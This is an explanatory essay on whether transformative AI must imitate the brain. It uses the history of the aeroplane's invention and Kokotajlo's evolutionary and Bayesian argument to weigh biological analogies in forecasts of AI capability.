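# Must transformative AI copy the brain? Biological analogies in arguments about AI capability

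## The question and its terms

Arguments about how capable artificial intelligence (AI) can become often rely on a comparison with the brain. Some people argue that AI will stall until engineers reproduce the things that brains do and AI systems do not. Others reply that AI need not copy the brain, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

Many neuroscientists support the case for learning from the brain. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) report on an August 2025 workshop of brain scientists, roboticists and AI researchers. They point out that large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word) lack, for example, a body and the ability to keep learning while people use them. They also hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence.

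In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo answers sceptics of AI by comparing them to an imaginary sceptic of flying machines in the late 1800s. The modern sceptic objects that brains probably do not learn by the method AI uses, and that a diagram of neurons may leave out chemistry that matters. The earlier sceptic objects that birds flap while the proposed machines have propellers, and that a diagram of bones and muscles may leave out the way air moves between feathers. The objections about birds were accurate, but aeroplanes flew anyway. Kokotajlo concludes that a list of differences is, on its own, almost no evidence that powerful AI is far off.

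The two sides often have different achievements in mind and mean different things by "must", so they can misunderstand each other even when they agree on every fact about brains.

### What AI would have to achieve

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly every cognitive task about as well as a capable human. Transformative AI need not be human-level. As Kokotajlo notes, sufficiently powerful tools for research and development would qualify, and so might a system that is worse than people in some respects and vastly better in others.

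In the 1990s IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but a human helper had to move its pieces. *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (Čevora, 2019) uses the episode to show that the tasks that are hard for people can be very different from those that are hard for computers. The rules of chess fit on one sheet of paper, but nobody could write down rules for recognising a chess piece of unfamiliar shape from any angle and in any light, which a small child can do at once.

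A system that designed drugs and computer chips faster than whole laboratories could transform research even if it could not reliably recognise a toy from behind. It would still fall short of human-level AI. An argument that recognising toys requires some feature of the brain would therefore support the claim that human-level AI needs that feature, but not that transformative AI does.

The label "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) blurs this distinction. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist who contributed a statement to the workshop report, observes that in the 2000s the term meant a machine with human-like generality, able to learn new tasks and adapt to new situations. By the 2020s it had come to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the economic sense. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) reports that OpenAI's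 president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing in September 2026 with those words. Kanan maintains that language models will not produce human-like AGI, but he expects them to give any person the equivalent of a large virtual workforce, so he and Brockman need not be contradicting each other.

### Brain cells and artificial units

A neuron is a cell that specialises in passing on signals. Branching fibres called dendrites collect input from other neurons, and a longer fibre, the axon, carries the output away. The cell maintains a small voltage across its outer membrane. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down, and if it rises past a threshold, the cell fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike or action potential along the axon. The junction between the axon and the next cell is a synapse. At most synapses, a spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which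 crosses a narrow gap and raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell. Synapses vary in strength. Experience changes these strengths, and most neuroscientists regard that change as a main physical basis of learning.

An artificial neural network is a program of many simple numerical units joined by adjustable weights. Each unit receives numbers x₁ to xₙ and computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

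Each weight w corresponds loosely to the strength of a synapse, and the constant b shifts the point at which the unit responds. The function f is usually simple. A common choice, the rectified linear function, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Engineers stack the units in layers, so the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

Training consists of finding good weights. The program compares the network's output with the desired output and expresses the error as a single number, the loss L. Backpropagation then works from the last layer back to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much L would change if each weight changed slightly. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

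w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over a very large number of examples.

Most large language models use a design called the transformer. It splits text into short pieces called tokens and represents each as a list of numbers. At every layer, a step called attention computes relevance scores for each position, one for the position itself and one for every earlier position. It converts these scores into proportions that add up to one, then combines information from those positions in those proportions. In "the vase hit the floor and it shattered", the position of "it" can draw heavily on "vase". Ordinary units then process the mixture. After many such layers, the network gives a probability for each possible next token. During training, backpropagation adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable.

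Čevora, a data scientist, is sceptical of some of the usual contrasts between biological and artificial neural networks. A spike is all-or-nothing while an artificial unit passes on a graded number, but a single spike seldom has much effect on the next neuron. The firing rate seems to matter more, and it is graded too. Neurons also respond to patterns in time, but n artificial units can represent a pattern of n on-or-off moments. Dendrites process signals before they reach the cell body, and additional units might match that processing too. On this account, many of the differences call for more units of the same simple kind. Čevora concedes that much else in the brain has no artificial counterpart. Neurons tire, hormones and salt concentrations modulate them, and glial cells, which biologists long thought only supported neurons, also process signals.

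Fellous and colleagues give more weight to how the networks operate over time. Biological learning proceeds over seconds, hours, years and, through evolution, millennia. A language model goes through long and expensive training, and then its weights stay fixed during use. Signals in most current models run in one direction, with little of the feedback common in the brain. The models also perform dense multiplications, while the brain uses sparse activity and needs little power. An average human brain runs on about 20 watts, which Psychiatric Times (2026) compares to a dim lightbulb.

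The same workshop report, however, names several resemblances. The filters that image-recognition networks pass over a picture were partly inspired by studies of the visual cortex, and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through rewards, has a parallel in the brain's dopamine system. But as of 2019, Čevora found no convincing demonstration of backpropagation in the brain, though he did not rule it out. Whether an artificial network is "like the brain" therefore depends on how closely one compares them, which a well-known scheme from vision science helps to make precise.

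### What could be copied

In *Vision* (1982), a founding work of computational neuroscience, David Marr insisted that a phenomenon must be explained at the appropriate level. He distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information, and explained them using a shop's cash register.

- Computational theory concerns what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds, because addition fits what we expect of a bill: the order of the goods makes no difference, and buying nothing costs nothing.
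- Representation and algorithm concern how it does so, for instance with Arabic numerals, adding from the right and carrying digits.
- Hardware implementation concerns the physical parts. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a register full of transistors.

Marr regarded the levels as only loosely coupled, with a wide choice of designs at each, but they do constrain one another. Biological wires are easy to produce in large numbers because they grow individually and in three dimensions, so a brain has on the order of 10,000 connections per nerve cell. The computers of Marr's day had about as many connections as logic gates, which favoured carrying out steps one after another. Two good solutions to the same problem may therefore look quite different when they run on different materials.

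Marr also supplied the comparison to feathers that runs through this debate, and he makes it twice in the book. In the later passage he writes that thinking only about synapses or neurons will never explain perception, "just as flight cannot be understood by studying only feathers", and adds that feathers make sense in the context of aerodynamics. This is a claim about explanation. Marr did not say that feathers are useless to a bird or that an engineer may ignore them. Someone who knows aerodynamics can ask what feathers contribute and whether another part could do the same.

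Such schemes draw on a comparison with computers that not everyone accepts. In *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette challenges the idea that brains are programmable, meaning that elements such as synaptic weights act as a program that could be modified arbitrarily to suit a goal. If he is right, the levels may be harder to separate in a brain than in a cash register, which would make brains harder to analyse. Whether a machine needs the same entanglement is a separate question.

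For the present dispute Marr's lowest level is too coarse, because it puts wiring, cells and molecules together. A finer ladder runs as follows.

| What is copied | What copying it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Achieving the same result | Crossing a room without a collision |
| Computation | Solving the same underlying problem | Estimating the time to a collision |
| Algorithm and learning rule | Following the same procedure and improving it in the same way | Strengthening connections between cells that fire together |
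| Wiring | Using the same pattern of connections | A hierarchy that detects edges first and objects later |
| Cells | Using parts that work in the same way | Units that spike and have active dendrites |
| Chemistry | Reproducing the molecules or their effects | Dopamine altering how readily synapses change |
| Body | Having the same kind of contact with the world | Eyes, hands and skin |

The list includes the body because people argue about it, although it is not a finer description of the brain. Task and computation are easy to confuse. A robot can cross a room by building a three-dimensional map and measuring distances on it. Cornelia Fermüller, one of the organisers of the 2025 workshop, notes that animals often act directly on cues such as time to contact, without a full model of their surroundings. The robot and the animal may both cross the room even though they have solved different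 problems.

A function is what a system achieves, such as remembering a new fact. A brain-specific mechanism, such as a lasting chemical change at a synapse, is a way brains achieve a function that other systems could in principle achieve differently. Borrowed wiring can also serve as an inductive bias, an assumption built into a design that makes some solutions easier to learn than others. Ali Minai, another participant in the workshop, argues that most AI systems need so much data because, unlike brains, they begin with very few such assumptions.

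One can believe in necessity high on the ladder and reject it lower down. Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, proposes that any system that has to survive in a changing environment must perform six basic computations, including ranking inputs by importance and distinguishing itself from its surroundings. He holds that none of them requires a particular physical material. He offers this as a working hypothesis, and it concerns systems that must keep themselves going. A research tool that engineers maintain and restart could be transformative without being adaptive in that sense.

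### Four meanings of "must"

The claim that AI must have some feature X to achieve some result T can mean at least four things. It can mean that T without X is logically contradictory. Remembering a new fact, for example, logically requires a change somewhere in the system, though not necessarily in a synapse. It can also mean that the laws of nature rule out T without X. Often it means that T without X would take more money, energy or data than anyone would spend. Finally, it can mean that nobody will achieve T without X before some date, such as 2035.

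A single working machine that achieves T and lacks X refutes both the logical and the physical claim. Marr mentions a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children. It played noughts and crosses by a method that cannot lose, so the game does not require electronics. But the machine is no evidence that anyone could afford to play chess on a wooden computer, or could have built one that plays chess by a given year.

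A machine without X refutes a claim about cost only if it costs no more than the budget the claim assumed. It refutes a claim about timing only if it first works before the date the claim stated. A machine that met both conditions would refute all four claims, but its existence alone would not refute them all.

The machine also has to achieve the T that the claim is about. An aeroplane disproves the claim that flying requires flapping. It also discredits the general inference from "nature does it this way" to "there is no other way", but it is not a counterexample to any particular claim about thinking.

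Mathematical results have a similar limit. Čevora appeals to a theorem that a sufficiently large artificial network can approximate any function. In its standard form, the theorem covers continuous functions over a bounded range of inputs. This weighs against the view that artificial units are in principle too simple to do what neurons do. However, the theorem does not establish how many units would be needed or, as Čevora acknowledges, whether training would find the right weights.

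Forecasts about AI mostly depend on cost and timing, so Kokotajlo sets two conditions for a sound argument that a missing feature will hold AI back: the feature is probably necessary for transformative AI, and engineers will not work it out fairly quickly once they have large enough networks and enough training time. He thinks one can make a decent case that data efficiency (how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill) meets these conditions, though the case did not persuade him.

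The available counterexamples depend on what machines can already do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's model for the hardest projects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, the new model beat its predecessor by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much. Its reliability is more modest. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites a test on real spreadsheets and reports in which the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly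 on all five attempts. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) adds that it is the first public OpenAI model rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. These are the developer's own figures and ratings. If they are roughly right, they refute any claim that these tasks physically require a living brain, and customers are evidently willing to pay the price of having a machine do them. They do not establish that the same methods will reach human-level AI, or when.

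## What the inventors of the aeroplane took from birds

Between George Cayley's first glider in 1804 and the Wright brothers' powered flights in December 1903, inventors working on flight disagreed about how closely to follow birds. Several published their measurements and their reasons, so it is possible to trace where their main ideas came from.

### Separating lift from propulsion

A bird's wing lifts the bird and drives it forward, and for centuries people who hoped to fly tried to build wings that did both. Hansen, Taylor and colleagues describe this history in *The Wind and Beyond* (2003), a documentary history for NASA. Its opening chapter, *The Achievement of Flight*, points out that the materials for a hang glider had existed for thousands of years, and gives the belief that people had to imitate birds as a major reason nobody succeeded.

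Cayley, an English country squire with a scientific education, rejected that belief. His glider of 1804 was no more than a metre long and had a fixed wing, a body, and a tail with horizontal and vertical surfaces. The wing supplied the lift and, as Anderson explains in *The Grand Designers*, gravity supplied the propulsion.

In a three-part paper of 1809–10, Cayley reduced flight to making a surface support a weight through "the application of power to the resistance of air". He called the idea of tying wings to a man's arms ridiculous, because a bird's chest muscles make up more than two-thirds of its muscular strength and a man has nothing comparable. But the power did not have to come from muscle, and he considered light steam engines and engines that burned gas under a piston.

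Cayley's numbers, however, came partly from birds. He weighed and measured many birds and chose the rook as his standard because it has about one square foot of wing per pound of weight. Rooks glide at about 34.5 feet per second (10.5 metres per second). Cayley's figures for flat plates tilted at six degrees imply that a flat wing would need about 37 feet per second to carry the same load, and he was convinced that the rook held its wing at an angle much smaller than six degrees. He suspected that the wing's hollow underside explained the difference.

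Cayley expected large craft to carry "a considerable portion of fixed sail", but he still thought of driving them with beating surfaces. He calculated that a slanting wing-beat would need less than a tenth of the speed of a stroke like an oar's, and he built a pair of beating wings to test propulsion. He followed birds in hiding the poles inside the cloth, just as feathered skin covers the thick bone of a wing. But he departed from them in using diagonal wire bracing, which he found could make a frame light and stiff, as a hollow quill is.

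### Lift, drag and power

In modern notation, the lift on a wing is

L = ½ρV²S·C_L

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed through it, S the area of the wing, and C_L a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. Doubling the speed quadruples the lift. Drag, the force that resists the motion, follows the same formula with a different coefficient.

In steady level flight, lift equals the weight W and thrust equals the drag D. An aircraft with a lift-to-drag ratio of 10 therefore needs one newton of thrust for every ten newtons of weight. Power is force times speed, so the power needed is

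P = D·V = W·V ÷ (L/D)

Cayley calculated that a man and machine weighing 200 pounds, with 200 square feet of wing, would hang in a wind of 35 feet per second if a cord held them with a pull of 21 pounds. The lift-to-drag ratio is about 9.5, and flying at that speed in still air would take 735 foot-pounds per second, or 1.3 horsepower. He left out the resistance of the body, so a real machine would need more power.

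Neither equation has a term for feathers or flapping. These features matter only because they affect the coefficients, the weight or the source of thrust, so an engineer who can get the same values another way does not need them.

### The curved wing

The German engineer Otto Lilienthal was the most explicit advocate of copying birds. In *Bird Flight as a Basis of Aviation*, published in German in 1889 and in English in 1911, he wrote that "we must take the bird for our model". He thought people could not hope to fly without the mechanical advantages of bird flight. He and his brother Gustav studied white storks in particular (*How the Stork Inspired Human Flight*, Flying).

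He also used a whirling apparatus to move flat and curved surfaces of equal area through still air at the same angle, and measured the horizontal and vertical forces on each. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to engineers in Chicago, Wilbur Wright (1901) credited him with discovering why curved wings do better. Air pushes on a flat plate at right angles to its surface, so tilting the plate to gain lift also turns part of the force backwards. On a curved wing the force usually leans further forward, which gives more lift and less drag.

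The Wrights checked this on their own glider in 1901. The machine weighed about 108 pounds. If the air had pushed at right angles to the wing, the wing alone would have produced about 24 pounds of drag at an angle of 13 degrees. The brothers measured 23 pounds of drag for the whole machine, including its frame and wires.

Lilienthal took the curved wing from birds and showed its value by experiment. He began gliding on fixed wings in 1891 and made about 2,000 glides. His weakness was control, because he steered by swinging his body to shift the centre of gravity. In 1896 a gust stalled his glider and he fell to his death. Wright estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years.

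### Engines without control

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, concentrated on measurement and power. He tested surfaces and propellers on whirling arms. In May 1896 his 30-pound steam-driven model, which had fixed wings one behind the other, flew well over half a mile.

Langley also announced a law that the power needed for flight falls as speed rises. According to the power equation, this is true only when the lift-to-drag ratio improves faster than the speed increases, which happened within the range of Langley's tests but does not happen in general. Wright observed that people had concluded from Langley's work that a machine must fly at 50 or 60 miles per hour, whereas curved wings made much lower speeds economical.

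Langley then enlarged his design to carry a man, assuming that results from models would hold at full size. Cayley had already pointed out that surface area grows with the square of length but weight grows with the cube, so doubling every dimension of a model doubles the load on each square foot of wing. Langley's full-size machine, on which the government had spent $75,000, fell into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December.

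Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, had fared no better in 1894. His biplane, which weighed nearly four tons and had two 180-horsepower steam engines, rose a few inches from its track and crashed into a guide rail. Langley and Maxim both used fixed wings and propellers, so they had abandoned flapping as completely as the Wrights later did, but this was evidently not enough to make their machines fly successfully.

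### Balance

Wright told the Chicago engineers that people already knew how to build adequate wings and engines, but that their inability to balance and steer still held them back. He said that flapping was a small part of a bird's job, but seemed to observers to be all the bird had to think about, because it had learned to balance so thoroughly that the skill was invisible.

The brothers controlled roll by twisting the wings. If one end of a wing meets the air at a greater angle than the other, that end produces more lift and the machine rolls. *The Achievement of Flight* traces the idea to Wilbur's observation that birds adjust their wings and tails in flight. In his lecture, Wright said only that he and his brother had contrived the system "after long study", so the lecture does not show how much of the idea came from birds.

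The Wrights' method of twisting the wings had little to do with bird anatomy. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, they describe it as a happy discovery that a pair of wings, one above the other, could be warped even though it seemed rigid. Octave Chanute, a railway engineer, had braced such wings like a bridge. The Wrights also removed the tail, which they considered a source of trouble, and put a small horizontal surface in front of the wings. This surface saved the pilot at least twice in 1901, when the glider lost all forward speed in the position that had been so dangerous for Lilienthal. The brothers later partly reversed their decision to remove the tail and fitted a vertical rudder behind the wings.

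### Correcting the tables

The Wrights' gliders also exposed errors in the figures that everyone was using. Experimenters of the time calculated lift as

L = k·S·V²·c

where k is the pressure in pounds on a square foot of flat plate that directly faces a wind of one mile per hour, and c is the fraction of that pressure which a particular wing receives at a particular angle. The accepted value of k was 0.005, and Lilienthal gave c as 0.545 for a curved wing at three degrees. With 308 square feet of wing in a wind of 17 miles per hour, the formula gives 243 pounds. That was just enough for the 1901 glider, which weighed 240 pounds with its pilot. In practice the wind would not hold up even the empty machine, at 100 pounds.

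Wright listed the likely causes. Their wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high, k was too large by at least 20 per cent, and Lilienthal's value for c was nearly 50 per cent above what the brothers' own first tests indicated. Together, these corrections reduce the 243 pounds to about 100. Wright added that two stacked wings lift somewhat less than a single wing of the same total area.

The curve of the wing also made the glider hard to control. The brothers had built it to the depth on which Lilienthal based his table, one part in twelve. They took off the upper wing and flew it in different winds like a kite. They saw from the way it pulled on its cord that the centre of lift moved backwards at small angles. They had designed the controls assuming it would keep moving forwards. They regained control by flattening the ribs.

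That autumn the Wrights built a small wind tunnel at home, 30 years after Francis Wenham built the first one, and systematically measured the forces on model wings. They used the results to design the wings of their 1902 glider and of the powered machine that followed.

### The power of the 1903 Flyer

The Flyer weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot, which is a force of about 3,300 newtons. In the telegram that Orville Wright sent home on 17 December, he gave the average speed through the air as 31 miles per hour, or 13.9 metres per second. For the lift-to-drag ratio, the 1901 glider offers a guide: it carried 240 pounds against a resistance of 40 pounds, a ratio of 6. With that value,

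P = 3,300 × 13.9 ÷ 6 ≈ 7,600 watts ≈ 10 horsepower

Under any reasonable assumptions, the Flyer had little power to spare. Its engine gave about 12 horsepower before losses in the propellers. If the propellers turned three-quarters of that into useful thrust, only 9 horsepower remained, and the Flyer's lift-to-drag ratio must have been closer to 7. Flying very near the ground, where drag is lower, may have helped.

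The Flyer would not have existed with older engines. When Chanute introduced Wright's lecture, he recalled that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. At that rate, a 12-horsepower engine would have weighed 720 pounds, almost as much as the entire Flyer with its pilot. By 1901, petrol engines weighed only 12½ to 15 pounds per horsepower. The timing of powered flight therefore depended on engines as well as on ideas about birds. Kokotajlo bases an argument about computing power on this trend in engine weight.

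### Ten million years

On 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's first crash, the New York Times published an editorial titled *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. It accepted that Langley's equations were probably correct and blamed the failure on the gap between calculations and what workmen can make out of wood, iron and canvas. It also argued that birds needed a great many generations to develop the right muscles, and that a bird keeps trying to fly when it needs to, while a machine is passive matter. If a bird with rudimentary wings took a thousand years to become a good flyer, and a bird with no wings took ten thousand, then mathematicians and mechanics might need "from one million to ten million years" to build a working flying machine.

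The Experimental Aircraft Association's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* prints the same sentence with "mechanicians" in place of "mechanics" and counts 69 days from the editorial to the Wrights' first powered flight. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) quotes a second editorial from the same newspaper, dated 10 December, which advised Langley to stop wasting his time and money on flying machines.

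The lower figure in the editorial was too high by a factor of about 200,000, even if the first machine that "will really fly" is dated to December 1908, when Wilbur flew 124.7 kilometres without landing. One could argue for that later date because the flights of 17 December 1903 were so short. The longest lasted 57 seconds, according to Orville's telegram, and the machine never flew again after that day.

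Each number is the supposed time for a bird multiplied by a thousand, and the writer didn't justify either one. The writer also treated the time evolution took as a minimum for engineers, but engineers can test a wing on its own and can begin by looking at a finished bird. The Wrights found that their wing had the wrong curve and corrected it within one summer.

The failures that the newspapers reported were also poor evidence of how much work remained. Wright had explained in 1901 that a boat that reaches 40 miles per hour with 1,000 horsepower will still move at 4 miles per hour with one, but an aeroplane with too little power cannot fly at all. Steamships could therefore improve gradually in public, while flying machines looked hopeless until nearly everything worked.

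### Did imitation hold flight back?

The best-known lesson for AI comes from Hayes and Ford's *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), which argues that the field should not take as its goal the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. In a section called "On Computational Wings", they say flight progressed rapidly once inventors stopped trying to imitate nature, set functional goals such as lift and lateral stability, and solved these one at a time by any available means. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, says more briefly that flight succeeded when the Wrights and others stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics.

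It is largely true that the inventors of the aeroplane did not copy birds. Cayley's decisive step was to use separate parts for lift and propulsion, which no bird does. The Wrights treated wings, power and balance as separate problems. No successful aeroplane of the period had feathers or flapped its wings.

In 1809 Cayley inferred the benefit of a concave wing from the flight of birds, and Lilienthal studied birds before he tested artificial surfaces. Hayes and Ford therefore go too far when they say that the aerofoil, the curved cross-section of a wing, "was not discovered in nature" because real bird wings are too complex and flexible to suggest it. The Wrights did at first fly without a vertical tail, but Cayley's glider had carried one almost a century before. John Lienhard thus also overstates the case in *The Airplane as a Bird*, a University of Houston radio essay, when he says that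 early designers left off vertical tails because birds have none.

The pioneers learned from birds to curve the wing and, if *The Achievement of Flight* is correct about Wilbur Wright's observations, to balance by changing the angle of the wings. But they did not learn from watching birds how much lift a given curve would produce, or how to twist a wing made of wood and cloth. Cayley also did not learn from birds that he could do without beating wings for propulsion. The inventors had to find out such things by building and measuring, and pilots had to learn balance by practice.

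Hayes and Ford concede that early imitation made good sense. When people know almost nothing about how a thing works, copying as much of it as possible is one way to discover which features are essential. The same aerodynamic principles turned out to apply to birds and machines, and feathers and flapping were only one way to use them.

Banerjee (2025), in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, endorses the comparison between flight and thinking but warns that it may be misleading, because flight obeys well-understood physical laws while intelligence is closely tied to goals, values and context. This contrast was less sharp for the inventors of the aeroplane, who did not fully understand flight. Cayley offered an explanation of why curved wings lift but added that it "may or may not be the true theory". The Wrights designed their machine from tables of measurements and flew it without a complete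 theory of the wing.

Aeroplanes still cannot do everything that birds do. Brooks, a roboticist, points out that they have not solved personal flight, since nobody can rise from the ground and perch in a tall tree, and says "a little more bird would not be all bad". Hayes and Ford mention the same gap but are untroubled by it, because they do not think engineers should be trying to reproduce birds. The aeroplane transformed travel without being able to perch, but someone who needed a machine that could perch would have reason to study birds' feet and wings.

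## Whether the brain's complexity is evidence that AI is hard

People who expect AI to progress slowly often point to the many features of the brain that AI lacks. For example, *why brains beat ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the brain probably has thousands of ways of processing information that AI does not have, that the brain's network keeps changing while an AI system's stays fixed, and that evolution has equipped people to learn socially. The post suggests that each of these features may be necessary for AGI.

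Kokotajlo wrote his January 2021 essay against arguments of this form. He uses birds and aeroplanes as an illustration, but most of his reasoning is about evolution.

### What evolution would do in either case

The argument has four steps.

1. Evolution tends to produce designs that are complicated, efficient and hard to understand, even where a simple and wasteful design would serve human purposes.
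2. Suppose that transformative AI needed only a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long. Human brains would still be complicated, efficient and hard to understand.
3. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely when that hypothesis is true.
4. The complexity, efficiency and mystery of the brain are therefore almost no evidence that transformative AI is hard to build.

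The third step is a general rule about evidence, which Kokotajlo relies on without stating it explicitly. He gives five reasons for the first two steps.

- Living things are generally hard to understand, even when a simple machine can do the same job. Before the Wrights, people watched buzzards glide from horizon to horizon, and few realised that air moves upwards as well as sideways. Engineers still lack a comprehensive aerodynamic theory of flapping.
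- A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth even more difficult. Clever specialised circuits that achieve the same in a smaller brain are a better bargain.
- Experience is expensive as well. An animal that needed a childhood ten times longer would have many more chances to be eaten or to have an accident, so evolution does better to build in some behaviour as instinct.
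- Refinements cost evolution very little to find, because it is already trying out millions of individuals over millions of generations.
- An animal with a blank but highly capable brain would leave few descendants, because nothing would make it want to reproduce. Perhaps most of the brain's complexity serves to give animals the right goals and adds little to their abilities.

The drawbacks of size and experience are the most persuasive of these, because they affect animals far more than engineers. A brain ten times larger than a human one would need about 200 watts, roughly twice what the whole body of a resting adult uses. A large data centre draws a million times as much power as that brain would, and a network can be trained without the risk from predators that an animal faces while it learns.

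Evolution's search over millions of generations can add refinements that engineers do not need, but it can also find essential features that are hard to find any other way. George (2017) argues in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?* that evolution found a set of inductive biases specific enough to make learning fast and general enough to suit a wide range of tasks. If he is right, a good part of the brain's complexity contributes to its abilities. Kokotajlo suggests that most of it serves to set goals, but he presents this as a guess.

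### The argument in numbers

Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which an observation should change a belief. Let S be the hypothesis that a simple network, if it is large enough and trains for long enough, would suffice for transformative AI. Let E be the observation that the brain has many important properties that nobody can explain or reproduce. The probability of S in the light of E is

P(S|E) = P(E|S)·P(S) ÷ [P(E|S)·P(S) + P(E|not S)·P(not S)]

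Kokotajlo gives no figures, so the following ones are only illustrative. Someone starts out 50% confident in S, and thinks a puzzling brain is 95% likely if S is true and 99% likely if S is false. Then

P(S|E) = 0.95 × 0.5 ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.475 ÷ 0.970 ≈ 0.49

The person's confidence falls by one percentage point. A starting confidence of 90% would fall to 89.6%, and one of 10% would fall to 9.6%. The argument therefore doesn't support optimism either. Someone who has other reasons to think scaling will probably fail can accept every step of the argument and still think so.

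Changing the inputs shows what would make the evidence strong. Each row of the table starts from 50% confidence in S.

| Chance of a puzzling brain if scaling suffices | Chance if it does not | Confidence in scaling afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 49% |
| 95% | 100% | 49% |
| 50% | 99% | 34% |
| 20% | 99% | 17% |
| 5% | 99% | 5% |

Raising the chance in the second column to certainty makes almost no difference. Only a low figure in the first column does, so a sceptic would have to show that evolution would probably have produced a simpler brain if a simple one were good enough. That might be true if extra brain tissue placed no demands on an animal, but it is hard to believe of animals that have to feed that tissue and give birth to young with larger heads.

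A sceptic might argue that small pieces of evidence add up, but the brain's properties are not independent pieces of evidence, because evolution is a common cause of all of them. If they were independent, twenty properties that each had the same ratio of 95 to 99 would together lower 50% to 30%, and a hundred would lower it to below 2%. But someone who already knows that evolution makes brains complicated will expect to hear of a twenty-first unexplained mechanism whether or not scaling suffices, so they learn less from each addition as the list grows.

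Other kinds of evidence could be much stronger. Suppose engineers built very large networks that lacked some feature of the brain, and these networks kept failing at an important task. If such a failure were 20% likely when scaling suffices and 80% likely when it does not, confidence that scaling suffices would fall from 50% to 20%.

The number of times an ability evolved is another possible clue to how hard it is to produce. Powered flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence seems to have evolved only once. This is some reason to think that intelligence is harder to reach than flight, but not a very strong one, since the disadvantages of a large brain and a long childhood could keep intelligence rare even if the design were easy to find.

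AI's inefficiency compared with the brain would hold back transformative AI only if the total bill came to more than anyone would pay. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, put the energy needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a human brain for about 5,700 years. OpenAI trained the model anyway, and a great many people can use a model once it exists. We can't tell from the comparison with the brain how large the bill for transformative AI would be.

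### A test for missing features

Kokotajlo calls the following pattern of argument bogus: the brain has some property X that seems important to how it works, nobody knows how to give X to an AI system, and evolution took a long time to produce X, so transformative AI is not near. He rejects it because many properties would still fit this description even if transformative AI were near.

To meet Kokotajlo's two conditions, a repaired argument must show that X is necessary and that it would be slow to arrive once networks match the brain in size and training. The second is hard to show because, Kokotajlo thinks, engineers would have three ways of getting X. They could search for it automatically, much more efficiently than evolution did. They could make their networks still larger, so that cruder versions of X would be enough. They could also use their ingenuity and take ideas from biology.

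He imagines two sceptics in 1895 to show how each condition can fail. One argues that flying machines will never be as energy-efficient as birds. That was largely correct, but people built useful aeroplanes that burned a lot of fuel, so matching birds' efficiency was not necessary. The other argues that nobody knows how to control a machine in the air. Control was necessary, as Lilienthal's death showed a year later, but the Wrights solved the problem well enough within a decade.

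A list of thousands of unnamed mechanisms cannot pass this test, because nobody can check whether an unnamed mechanism is necessary or how long it would take to build. A network that keeps changing during use is specific enough to examine, because researchers can ask which transformative systems could work without this feature and what engineers have already tried instead.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who summarised the essay for the Alignment Newsletter, thought the argument seemed generally right. The argument does not settle how much engineers will have to discover besides size and training. Kokotajlo calls this extra ingredient "special sauce" and considers it the biggest source of uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. The amount needed could range from so little that engineers work out the details within a few years to about as much as evolution put into the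 brain. The brain's complexity shows that evolution used a lot of special sauce, but it is a poor guide to how much was needed.

### Engine power and bird muscle

Kokotajlo supports the optimistic extreme with a graph of engines' power-to-weight ratio over time, which also marks the ratio for bird muscle. Engines improve steadily, and heavier-than-air flight begins around when they match the muscle. He guessed at this relationship before he had the data. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wright Flyer's engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle, then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect the rest. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

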